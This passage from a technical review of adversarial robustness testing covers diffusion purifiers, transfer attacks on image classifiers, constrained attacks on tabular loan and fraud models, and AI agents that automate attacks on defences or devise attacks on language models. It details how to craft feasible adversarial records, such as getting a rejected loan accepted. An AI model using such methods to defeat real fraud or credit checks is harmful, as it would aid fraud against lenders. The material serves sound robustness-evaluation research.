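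The lowest scores come from a different kind of attack by the same group, which makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a denoiser tends to leave in place. In *TARO* (2026), a version of DiffPure scored 0.0% against it on CIFAR-10. The attack limits how different the image looks and has no ℓ∞ limit, so the 0.0% isn't comparable with the 63.9%. The test also covered only 64 images, in three trials. *TARO* proposes a purifier that did much better, but no outside group has yet shown whether it holds up.

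Purifiers also seem to share weaknesses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran PGD with averaged gradients against one public diffusion purifier, then tested the resulting images on other purifiers based on filtering, compression and diffusion. At a budget of 4/255, the average success rate was 80.4% on images that all the systems had labelled correctly. All the systems used the same classifier behind the purifier, which gave the attacker an advantage that a typical outsider would not have.

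*Keep It Real* (2025) found some purifiers much harder to break than others. With one that compresses and rebuilds the image, accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under white-box PGD, but a black-box attack lowered it to 48.76%. An adaptive attack that approximated the compressor's gradient with a separate network lowered it to 0.98%. Compressors that produce more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under the same kinds of adaptive attack.

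Adversarial training has so far held up better than any of these. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, though it scales poorly to large models and protects only against the type of change used in training. Testers still need some care, because Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES, a popular variant, masks gradients under some training settings.

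### Automated testing since 2025

Tramèr and Carlini wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. They later helped build *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well AI agents can carry out these attacks. It contains 75 implementations of image defences, of which 51 come from research code and 24 from a teaching course that rewrote published defences to be easy to analyse. An agent succeeds if its attack cuts accuracy to less than half its level on unaltered images.

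Their best combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the research ones. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, but the two did almost equally well on the course defences (79% and 75%). These results are for models from 2025, so agents can probably do better now.

The preprint by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) shows where the agents got stuck. It split the job into four steps and counted how many of the 51 research defences the best agent at that time, using Claude Sonnet 3.7, got through at each:

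| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and get its output | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Get FGSM to work | 13 |
| Get PGD to work | 11 |

It failed on 29 defences before any attack had begun. No model in the preprint broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. The agents also never managed to correct gradients that pointed the wrong way, which human attackers consider the real task. Each attempt cost $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model, which is cheap enough to try on every new defence.

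A successful attack in this benchmark doesn't prove that a published defence is broken, because the researchers simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings for others. They could also reproduce only 46 of the 211 suitable papers with public code.

Talluri's tool is more conventional. It bundles more than 50 attacks and first screens each model with a measure of how well the network separates categories internally. This measure runs about 30 times faster than PGD. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models, the screening ranked models much as AutoAttack did (a rank correlation of at least 0.81), and 92% of its warnings about gradient masking were correct. The 92% figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening missed, which matters more to a tester. The measure's inventors validated it only on convolutional networks, and a single researcher built the tool.

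AI agents have also begun to design attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks that beat more than 30 existing methods against language models.

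## How far apart are the three tests on image classifiers?

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues ran all three tests on one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. They attacked it first using its own gradients, then with altered images made on two substitute networks of the same design. One substitute had the same adversarial training but started from different random weights, and the other was trained only on unaltered images.

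| Attack | Source of the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| FGSM | Adversarially trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Adversarially trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM | Normally trained copy | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Normally trained copy | 86.0% |

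FGSM lowers accuracy by 31.2 percentage points. Twenty steps of PGD lower it by another 10.3 points, so about 1,000 of the 10,000 test images have an adversarial example that a single step misses because the loss curves around them. AutoAttack, a much more thorough search, lowers accuracy only a little further, leaving 44.04% accuracy on the version of this model that Croce and Hein tested.

Comparing the transfer figures with 45.8% would be unfair because the transferred images were made with only seven steps. The network's accuracy is 50.0% when the seven steps use its own gradients and 64.2% when they use those of the adversarially trained copy, a difference of 14.2 points. The copy is about as good a substitute as an outsider could get, since it has the target's design, training data and training method. Even so, the transfer attack lowers accuracy by only 23.1 points, which is 62% of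 the 37.3 points lost to the white-box attack.

PGD examples made on the normally trained substitute lower the target's accuracy by only 1.3 points, to 86.0%, as the fragile-features account of transfer predicts. A tester who had only this substitute would therefore overestimate the target's robust accuracy, which is at most 45.8%.

The choice of loss also matters more for transfer than for a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues ran 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss in place of cross-entropy. Using the network's own gradients, this attack reduced accuracy to 46.8%, almost as low as 20 steps of ordinary PGD. When transferred from the adversarially trained copy, it was much weaker, leaving accuracy at 78.7% compared with 64.2% for ordinary PGD. This is probably because the loss stops pushing once the substitute is wrong, which is too early for a transfer attack. On MNIST, they also tried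 a version that requires the substitute to be wrong by a wide margin. It transferred slightly better (96.4% accuracy against 97.0%), which supports this explanation.

### Four attacks, four rankings

Mądry and colleagues trained two more networks of the same wide design, one on unaltered images and one on FGSM examples. The table gives the accuracy of all three networks at 8/255. The transferred examples come from seven-step PGD on separately trained networks.

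| Attack | Normally trained | Trained on FGSM | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |
| PGD, transferred from a normally trained network | 0.0% | 56.5% | 86.0% |
| PGD, transferred from a PGD-trained network | 79.7% | 71.6% | 64.2% |

Each attack ranks the three networks differently. FGSM makes the FGSM-trained network look best because of the label leaking described earlier, but PGD reduces that network's accuracy to zero. Both transfer attacks make it look more robust than it is.

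The last row is the strangest because it ranks the PGD-trained network last and the normally trained network first, even though PGD fools the latter on nearly every image. Subtracting the errors each network made without an attack leaves the order unchanged, with losses of 15.5, 18.7 and 23.1 points from first to last. Examples from a PGD-trained substitute mostly fool networks that resemble it, so a tester who compares models using one substitute may be measuring how closely each model resembles that substitute.

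In the first column, the transfer attack beat the white-box attack by 3.5 points. Though small, this gap is one of the five warning signs, and it means that 20 steps of PGD missed adversarial examples even on an undefended network.

### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues published a much larger transfer test in February 2026. They used 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible dataset and a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet. The iterative attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255. Unless stated otherwise, they made the adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and tried them on seven other undefended networks and five defended ones.

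Four of the undefended targets were vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. The table gives the average attack success rate for each group.

| Attack | ResNet-50 itself | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
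| Momentum and variance tuning | 99.6% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| PGN | 98.7% | 86.8% | 67.3% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |

I-FGSM succeeds twice as often as FGSM on the substitute, but less often on all 12 other models. FGSM's lead is largest on VGG-16 (54.6% against 36.5%), the earlier example of overfitting to the substitute.

The published averages understate the gap between FGSM and I-FGSM by more than half because they include the substitute, a ResNet-50. The averages are 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM with the substitute, and about 28.7% and 21.7% without it.

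This reversal doesn't always occur. PGD usually transferred better than FGSM between the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues when both networks had the same kind of training. From one normally trained wide network to another, accuracy was 0.0% under PGD and 21.3% under FGSM. But on MNIST, when the substitute had a different convolutional design from the target, accuracy was 95.4% under FGSM and 96.4% under 40-step PGD. Extra steps seem to strengthen a transfer attack when the substitute closely resembles the target and weaken it otherwise. This is a reasonable guess more than a finding, because the experiments also differ in dataset, budget and number of steps.

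Attacks made on a ResNet-50 transfer much less well to transformers. FGSM's success rate falls from 45.2% on the convolutional networks to 16.0% on the transformers, where I-FGSM's is only 12.3%. A tester who ran plain I-FGSM from a ResNet-50 against a transformer could easily mistake the effect of the different architectures for robustness.

With the same substitute and budget, MEF succeeds on 81.6% of images across the four transformers, which shows how large that mistake would be. MEF and PGN both look for flat regions of high loss, which are more likely than sharp peaks to carry over from the substitute to the target. PGN penalises steep gradients around the altered image, and MEF searches for an image whose lowest-loss neighbours still have a high loss.

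Ten of the 21 gradient-based methods that the benchmark lists after variance tuning have lower averages than it does, so newer methods aren't always better. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons of new methods with weak older ones. They also point out that many recent attacks compute gradients on several altered copies of the image at every step, so part of the gain comes from extra computation, which they ask researchers to report.

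Transfer attacks work much better with several substitutes than with one. The simplest attack of this kind in the benchmark uses momentum and averages over four convolutional networks. Its published average success rate is 66.8%, but that includes the four networks it had full access to. On the other nine models it averages 52.2%, compared with 27.7% for the same kind of attack with the ResNet-50 as its only substitute.

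### Errors that were there before the attack

One of the defended targets in the benchmark is a network adversarially trained with the fast one-step method of Wong and colleagues. FGSM has a 40.0% success rate against it, I-FGSM 39.7%, and momentum 40.6%, a spread of less than one percentage point.

This benchmark's success rate includes images that the target mislabels without an attack. Wang and colleagues don't report this network's error rate on unaltered images, but the lowest success rate for an untargeted attack on it is 38.4%, so the error rate is probably between 38% and 40%. FGSM and I-FGSM therefore had almost no effect on this target. Even MEF, at 47.6%, added only about nine points.

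Targeted attacks give a second check, because a network's ordinary mistakes rarely match a label the attacker has chosen. Of the benchmark's 25 targeted success rates against this classifier, 24 are 0.3% or lower. One of these attacks, L2T, produced the chosen label on 93.6% of images against a transformer and on 0.2% against this classifier.

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count an attack as successful only if it changes the model's answer, and use a perturbation budget of 4/255. One of the strongest transfer attacks, LGV, keeps training the substitute at a high learning rate to get a varied group of networks, then attacks them in turn. Its success rate was 87.39% against undefended targets and 2.17% against an adversarially trained model from 2020.

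That is far from 40%, and most of the difference comes from how the two figures are counted. Oddly, their measure also counts wrong answers that the attack corrects, but this matters little when so few answers change.

A network with fewer clean errors can look more resistant to transferred examples than it is. Mądry and colleagues concluded that larger networks resist these examples better. When PGD examples were transferred between two PGD-trained networks, accuracy was 57.7% for small networks and 64.2% for wide ones. But clean accuracy was 79.4% for the small network and 87.3% for the wide one, so the attack lowered accuracy by 21.7 and 23.1 points. In this comparison, the extra size improved clean accuracy but had no visible effect on the loss from transfer.

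### Matching the target's training

Most benchmarks use adversarial examples made on undefended substitutes. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested defended substitutes in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine attacks and 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, and the perturbation budgets were the usual ones. The table gives error rates averaged over the nine attacks. The defended substitute is the one with the median score under AutoAttack.

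| Substitute | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.98% | 12.28% | 24.22% | 28.34% |
| Undefended | 77.41% | 14.82% | 57.43% | 30.04% |
| Defended | 26.83% | 21.28% | 32.38% | 32.56% |

Transfer attacks work best when the substitute model and the target are both defended or both undefended. Attacks made on undefended substitutes greatly raise the error rate of undefended targets but add only about two points to that of defended ones. Attacks made on defended substitutes do far less damage to undefended targets, but they add 9.0 points to the error rate of defended targets on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet.

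A real attacker would choose the best attack, not the average one. The best of the nine attacks raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points when it used undefended substitutes. The best attack with a defended substitute raised it by 17.19 points. Benchmarks that use only undefended substitutes therefore understate the increase in error by 12.58 points.

For ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues put the understatement at 4.22 points, using a game-theory model in which the defender sometimes deploys an undefended classifier so that the attacker can't be sure which one is in use. The simple difference between the best attacks is almost the same, at 4.40 points.

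The substitute only needs some adversarial training, and more robustness doesn't seem to help. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the list, and used each one to attack all the other models. For every attack, the correlation between a substitute's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten substitutes, they could have missed a moderate correlation.

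LGV was an exception. Even when it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, it produced a 95.48% error rate on undefended targets, while most of the other attacks stayed below 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that LGV's extra training removes the substitute's robustness, leaving the attacker with a normal network.

In the ImageNet experiment described earlier, Awad and colleagues also found that robust substitutes work best against robust targets. But their robust substitutes worked better against standard targets too, which contradicts the table above. Two differences in conditions could explain this: their budget was 16/255, four times as large as the table's, and they trained their robust models against changes of only 2/255. Light adversarial training may smooth a network's loss while leaving many of its fragile patterns in place, which would make the network a good substitute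 for both kinds of target.

Their results for single pairs of models support the matching idea in one respect. Against standard targets, the robust version of a substitute beat the standard version in 27 of 32 pairs. Four of the five exceptions were close relatives, such as a small and a large DenseNet, or EfficientNet-B0 and MobileNetV3, which borrows parts of its design. An attacker who has a model very similar to the target should use the standard version of it.

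Robust and standard models both lost between 51 and 52 points of accuracy on examples from robust substitutes, though Awad and colleagues also describe the robust models as even more vulnerable. The robust models averaged 64.3% on the unaltered images and the standard ones 78.3%, so the robust models lost a larger share of the images they first got right, about 80% against 66%.

Other ways of retraining the substitute also make transfer attacks more successful. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, DRA had the highest success rate against the adversarially trained target, 70.8%. It fine-tunes the ResNet-50 substitute so that its gradients follow the distribution of images in each category. DRA's success rate was about 30 points above the target's ordinary error rate, compared with about nine points for MEF, which doesn't retrain the substitute.

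Djilani and colleagues found that robust substitutes raised success rates by an average of 6.49 percentage points across the attacks and targets they tested. Their largest example is BASES, which attacks several substitutes at once and adjusts their weights according to the target's outputs. Against the most robust models, its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when it used recent robust models as substitutes. They conclude that publishing a better defence also gives attackers a better substitute.

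### What a weak transfer result leaves open

A transfer test can greatly overstate a classifier's robustness. In tests by Awad and colleagues, eight robust models kept 48.09% accuracy against adversarial examples transferred from standard substitutes at 16/255, but averaged only about 10% under 20 steps of white-box PGD at a smaller perturbation of 5/255.

An attacker with a budget of 16/255 can make any change that fits within 5/255, so the true robust accuracy at 16/255 is at most about 10%, allowing for the different samples of images. The transfer test overestimated robust accuracy by at least 38 points. Even the attacks from robust substitutes, with more than three times the budget, reduced accuracy slightly less than PGD with direct access.

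A failed transfer attack can therefore mean that the target is robust, that the substitute had the wrong training or design, or that the attack fitted the substitute too closely. The result alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

A weak result is still evidence about a particular attacker, one who has these substitutes, uses these methods and can't query the target. Fenaux and colleagues consider this kind of attacker the most realistic because companies guard their weights and can limit queries. For an attacker who has only ordinary image networks, the 86.0% on the 2017 CIFAR-10 network is a fair estimate of the outcome. But that attacker could download a robust substitute from RobustBench today, which would make the estimate out of date even though the target had not changed.

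White-box robustness is a better guide to robustness against attackers who can't see the model's internals, as we would expect from the earlier case for white-box testing. Djilani and colleagues found that models built to withstand AutoAttack also withstood black-box attacks better.

When a transfer attack rarely fools the target, a tester can learn more by checking that the same altered images fool the substitute and an undefended model for the same task. If they do, a broken attack probably isn't the reason for the weak result. The tester should also include substitutes with the same kind of training as the target, use an attack designed for transfer, and exclude images the target misclassified before they were altered.

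Even with defended substitutes, a transfer test misses many of the errors that AutoAttack finds. Going by Bunzel's averages, AutoAttack lowers the accuracy of RobustBench models by about 34 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet. On a similar set of targets, the best transfer attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran with defended substitutes lowered accuracy by about 17 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet.

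## How must the attacks change for tabular data?

FGSM and PGD suit images because every pixel uses the same scale, the attacker may change any pixel, and almost any small change leaves a valid picture. Tabular data lacks these properties. A loan application might contain an income in dollars, a purpose chosen from a list, a date of birth that the applicant can't change, and a monthly instalment calculated from other columns.

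A single ε makes sense only after the tester puts the columns on a common scale, since a change of 5 is trivial for an income in dollars and huge for a number of children. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) rescales each numeric column to run from 0 to 1 and uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, holding 1 if the record belongs to that category and 0 if not. With ε = 0.05, an attack can then change each numeric value by up to 5% of its column's range. But the range depends on extreme values, so if one person in the data earns $10 million, the attack can change anyone's income by up to about $500,000.

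Testers can measure changes in standard deviations instead, but the budget may still be too large. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used budgets of up to 0.50 standard deviations on network traffic and warns that the largest may be unrealistic for some columns.

### Attacking one loan application

Suppose someone asks to borrow $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month. The lender sets the rate, offers terms of 36 or 60 months only, and computes the instalment I from the amount L, the monthly rate R and the term T:

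I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

In this case the formula gives $332.14. It is one of ten relations between columns that *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) identified in data from the loan company Lending Club.

Suppose also that a linear model rejects any application with more than 0 risk points and gives this one 40. Each extra dollar of instalment adds 1 point, each extra $1,000 borrowed removes 5, and extending the term from 36 to 60 months removes 100. The amount column runs from $0 to $30,000 and the instalment column from $0 to $1,000, so ε = 0.05 allows changes of up to $1,500 in the amount, $50 in the instalment and 1.2 months in the term.

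| Record | Amount | Term | Instalment | Points | Decision | Could it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | 36 | $332.14 | 40.0 | Rejected | Yes |
| After FGSM | $11,500 | 37.2 | $282.14 | −22.5 | Accepted | No |
| After FGSM and repair | $11,500 | 36 | $381.96 | 82.3 | Rejected | Yes |
| Smaller loan | $8,500 | 36 | $282.32 | −2.3 | Accepted | Yes |
| Longer loan | $10,000 | 60 | $222.44 | −169.7 | Accepted | Yes |

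FGSM finds the worst allowed change for a linear model with two classes, and the model accepts the altered record. But the lender offers no 37.2-month loan, and $282.14 a month over that term would not repay $11,500. A tester who doesn't check whether the altered record is possible would count the attack as a success and overstate the model's weakness.

Now suppose the tester repairs the record by rounding the term back to 36 and recomputing the instalment. The model rejects the result, with more points than before. The tester would also be wrong to conclude from this that the model is robust on this application, because asking for $8,500 instead changes no column by more than ε, breaks no rule, and gets the loan accepted. FGSM raised the amount because the gradient treats the amount and the instalment as independent. A larger amount lowers the score if nothing else changes, but in a real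 application it also raises the instalment, which adds more points than the larger amount removes.

Both errors occur in real tests. Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD on a neural network trained on the loan data, and none of the altered applications that fooled the network was valid. After a solver moved them to nearby valid records, none fooled it any more, although valid adversarial examples existed for nearly all the applications.

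Crude repair is still in use. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a testing tool that rounds whole-number columns and keeps only the highest category value when an attack leaves several partly switched on. Plain rounding would turn 37.2 months into 37, which the lender doesn't offer either. The tool's list of invalid cases covers only broken category codes, so it would also accept a wrong instalment.

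### The rules of a valid record

A feasible example is a changed record that could exist. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines feasibility with four kinds of rule. The attacker can't change some columns, such as the 19 that the lender controls in the loan data. Numeric columns have a minimum and a maximum. Each column has a type, such as a whole number or a category. Some columns also depend on others, so in data on phishing links, for example, the hostname can't be longer than the whole address.

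There can be many of these rules. For example, a dataset of network traffic from infected computers has 756 columns, of which the attacker can change 432, and 360 relations between columns.

Most testers who enforce such relations write them by hand, but some extract them from the data. *CaFA* (2025) mines "denial constraints", which are database rules that forbid certain combinations of values. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), it then perturbs each column according to its type and uses a solver to make the record satisfy the rules by changing only some of the columns. Mining may turn a coincidence in the data into a rule that forbids records that could exist, which makes the model look more robust than it is. It can also miss a rule and let impossible records through.

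Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 papers that introduced attacks on tabular models. The attacks respected types or ranges in 38 papers, left fixed columns unchanged in 33, and preserved relations between columns in 28. Only 13 met all three constraints. General practice is probably worse, because the review excluded studies that only applied existing attacks, and a researcher who runs an image attack from a standard library is less likely to have considered these constraints. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026) still lets the attacker change every column and lists this as a limitation.

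### What counts as a small change

The usual argument for small budgets is that people can't see the difference between the original image and the altered one, but anyone can read the numbers in a table. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) ask whether it is imperceptible to raise a payment from $200 to $201, or to send it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. They don't think the question has a good answer or matters much to a fraudster.

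He and colleagues use four measurements in place of visibility. Two are the distance between the original and altered records and the number of columns changed. Another tests whether the altered record is an outlier, given how the columns usually vary together. The last divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so a change of the same size counts for more in a column that barely varies.

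In the loan example, the smaller loan and the longer loan each change two columns, so they are equally far from the original when distance is the number of columns changed. By ℓ2 distance on the rescaled columns, the longer loan is about 14 times as far from the original as the smaller one (1.01 against 0.07), even though the applicant only has to tick a different box.

Changing a category also produces a large ℓ2 distance. One one-hot column goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, for a distance of √2, or about 1.41. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues attacked the loan models with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 on columns scaled from 0 to 1. No attack within that budget could change a category or switch the term, so their results don't show how the models handle applicants who do either.

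AURORA has the opposite problem, because an attack could change every category in a record and still count as a full success. It counts each change of category as 2 and sets its limit at twice the number of categorical columns, plus an allowance for the numeric ones. Beyond the limit, a success counts for less the further the record has moved, but its weight never reaches zero.

Kireev and colleagues propose measuring a change by what it costs the attacker. The longer loan costs the applicant about $1,390 in extra interest, and the smaller one leaves them $1,500 short, so the two cost about the same. Costs can also differ by direction, since raising a value may be harder than lowering it. In a second version, the attacker goes ahead only if the gain exceeds the cost by some margin, so a fraudster can spend more on disguising a $2,000 payment than a $200 one. The defender has to guess these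 costs, but guessing low is safe because a model that is robust to attackers with low costs is also robust to those with higher ones.

A record is plausible if someone who knows the field would believe it. An income that doesn't fit the applicant's job might make a loan officer suspicious even if it breaks no written rule. Only 11 of the 53 papers in the review considered plausibility, while 34 used an ordinary norm in the attack, as image attacks do.

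A small change to a record can also change the right answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of switching an applicant from "employed" to "unemployed", after which a rejection may be correct. Similarly, someone with a lower instalment may be more likely to repay, in which case accepting the longer loan would be correct. Kireev and colleagues don't require the true label to stay the same, because an attacker who gets what they want with a feasible, affordable record is a threat regardless. This argument is convincing for fraud, where a stolen card stays stolen whatever the payment looks like, but less so for loans.

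### Building the rules into PGD

Constrained PGD, which Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021, subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss that PGD tries to raise. Each rule becomes a number that is zero when the record obeys it and grows as the record moves away:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | a − b if that is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a equals b | The size of the gap between a and b |
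| a is one of several allowed values | The distance from a to the nearest allowed value |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller penalty |

After FGSM, the loan's term is 1.2 months from the nearest allowed value. The formula gives an instalment of $371.72 for that amount and term, so the stated $282.14 is $89.58 too low. Suppose the attack loses one point for each dollar of this gap. Lowering the amount by $1,000 closes about $32 of the gap, which adds about 32 points, while the change in the model's score subtracts only 5. The penalty therefore reverses the change in the amount, moving it toward the smaller loan that FGSM missed.

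The 2021 attack's step size started at ε/10 and shrank on a fixed schedule. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy gave it ten steps in their 2024 comparison, which makes each step a tenth of the one before. If every gradient has length one, the steps add up to about 0.11ε, so the attack can use only about a ninth of its budget. The phishing test described earlier had the same fault, and it may explain much of the attack's poor results.

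Their replacement, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), combines the penalties with the automatic step sizes of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD and a repair at every step:

1. Start from the original record. A separate run starts from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss minus the penalties.
3. Step along the gradient and project the record back into the budget, mixing in part of the previous move as Auto-PGD does.
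4. Repair the record by recomputing every column that a rule sets equal to a formula, such as the instalment.
5. Keep the record if its loss minus penalties is the highest so far.
6. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled, by the same rule as Auto-PGD.

Once the repair has made the instalment match the formula, the penalty for that rule is zero and no longer gives a direction, so the next gradient may favour a larger loan again. Some attacks avoid this by building the relation into the gradient. The review describes ConAML, an attack for industrial control systems that computes gradients for the independent columns and adjusts the dependent ones to match. In the loan example, the gradient would include both the 33 points that an extra $1,000 adds through the instalment and the 5 it removes, so the attack would lower the amount immediately.

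CAPGD also repairs a record after projecting it, so a recomputed column can fall outside the budget. The record can also still break some rules, because the penalties discourage violations without preventing them. An attack therefore counts as successful only if a final check finds that the record obeys every rule, stays within ε and gets the wrong label. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy count anything else as a correct classification, so invalid records cannot make the model look weaker than it is.

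### Searching where the gradient fails

Penalties work badly for features that can take only certain values. The penalty on the loan's term is 0 at 36 months, rises to 12 at 48 and falls to 0 again at 60. It pushes an attack that has reached 40 months back to 36, even if the classifier would accept a 60-month loan.

The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) therefore runs CAPGD on every record, then runs MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that doesn't use gradients, on the records where CAPGD fails. MOEVA starts with many copies of the original record, which obeys all the rules. It then repeatedly makes new records by mixing the columns of existing ones, changes some values at random while leaving fixed columns alone, and scores the results on the model's probability for the correct label, the distance from the original, and the total penalty. The first records it discards are those for which another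 record is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. A random change can take the term directly from 36 to 60, without passing through 48, if the budget allows a change that large.

Running CAPGD before MOEVA saves a lot of computation. In the 2024 settings, CAPGD takes ten steps from each of two starting points, or about 20 gradients per record. MOEVA creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations, which takes about 10,000 model evaluations per record attacked. Robustness is measured by the worst case over both attacks, as with the four attacks in AutoAttack.

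### Models without a gradient

Many of the models that banks and security companies use on tabular data are decision trees or large groups of them. These groups include random forests and boosted trees, such as the popular XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. *FraudBench* (2026) lists tree-based models among the practical requirements of fraud detection that earlier testing neglected.

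A tree applies a series of tests such as "is the instalment above $300?" and returns a fixed score for each combination of answers. Changing an instalment of $332.14 by a cent changes none of the answers, so the score stays the same and the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where the score jumps and the gradient is undefined. The same is true of a sum of a thousand trees, which just has more thresholds. FGSM would return the original record and PGD would never leave its starting point, so a tester could mistake the failed attacks for perfect robustness.

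One way around this is a transfer attack, in which the tester trains a neural network on the same data, runs CAPGD on it, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the trees. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked random forests and XGBoost using substitutes that need no training on the task. These substitutes are pretrained on synthetic tables and classify a new record after reading labelled examples. The earlier doubts about substitutes still apply, and the tabular literature has done little to settle them, since only 15 of the 53 papers in the review measured transfer.

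A tester can also search using only the trees' outputs. MOEVA needs just the predicted probabilities, and four of AURORA's five attacks work through queries. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) adapts a method that needs only the final label to tables with mixed column types. Such methods typically start with a record that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. Query methods that estimate a gradient by slightly changing one column at a time are a poor choice, because the estimate is also zero when the change is too small to cross a threshold.

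For a single decision tree, a tester can also find the smallest possible change that causes a misclassification. The records that reach each leaf form a box, with a lowest and highest value for each column. The tester finds the nearest valid record in each leaf with the wrong label, and the closest of these gives the smallest change. If none is within the budget, the tree is robust on that application. For example, if a tree rejects every loan with an instalment above $300, the applicant can stay within that limit by borrowing up to about $9,032 over 36 months or by taking the 60-month loan.

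Forests are harder, because the score depends on one leaf from every tree. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have about 10 to the power 150 combinations of leaves, though most are impossible because their thresholds contradict each other. A solver like the one Tjeng and colleagues used on small networks can search the combinations without listing them all, using a yes-or-no variable for each threshold. It can also enforce some of the record's rules directly. The choice between 36 and 60 months is a yes-or-no variable, and with the rate fixed at 1%, the instalment is 0.0332 times the amount for 36 months and 0.0222 times the amount for 60. The time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the forest, but a solver that runs out of time can still give bounds on the smallest change that would succeed.

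## What do the results on tabular classifiers show?

PGD usually finds many more errors than FGSM on photographs, but on tables the two often find about as many. He et al. compared FGSM, BIM and PGD, with random noise as a baseline, on 11 datasets that included census records, electricity prices, wine ratings and breast-cancer samples. On each dataset they attacked a logistic regression, a small fully connected network, and two transformers designed for tables, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer, using budgets from 0.01 to 1.

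They also included two attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error, Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the model as linear, moves the record to where the label should change, and repeats until the label changes.

Some of the benchmark's terms are misleading. In one passage it calls FGSM, BIM and PGD "unbounded" and the two smallest-change attacks "bounded", the reverse of common use and of its own definitions. Its attack success rate counts every misclassified input, including those the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression is only 63.7% accurate on the particle-physics dataset Higgs, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 36% success rate.

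### Why FGSM keeps up with PGD

On four of the eight purely numeric datasets, the success rates of FGSM, BIM and PGD rise almost identically as the budget grows. He et al. conclude that FGSM often does about as well as the slower attacks. On images, by contrast, the normally trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry et al. had 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD.

Part of the tie between FGSM and PGD was unavoidable. FGSM already finds the worst allowed change for a two-class logistic regression, so PGD can't do better there. Two-class problems also have only one incorrect label, so a single step can't target a poorly chosen one.

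PGD may also have been weaker than it should have been. He and colleagues describe ten steps of ε/10 from a random start. With those settings, a column whose perturbation starts at −ε can only get back to its original value, and on a linear model the attack would have about three-quarters of FGSM's effect on average. Elsewhere they give BIM's step size as 0.2, so it's hard to be sure what they ran.

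Step size affected how well BIM worked on the FT-Transformer. As the budget grew, BIM's success rate fell from about 35% to nearly 0% on the breast-cancer data, and from 100% to about 40% on MiniBooNE, another physics dataset. A model can't become more robust as the budget grows, so the attack must have been at fault. When He and colleagues cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20, the success rate stayed high at every budget.

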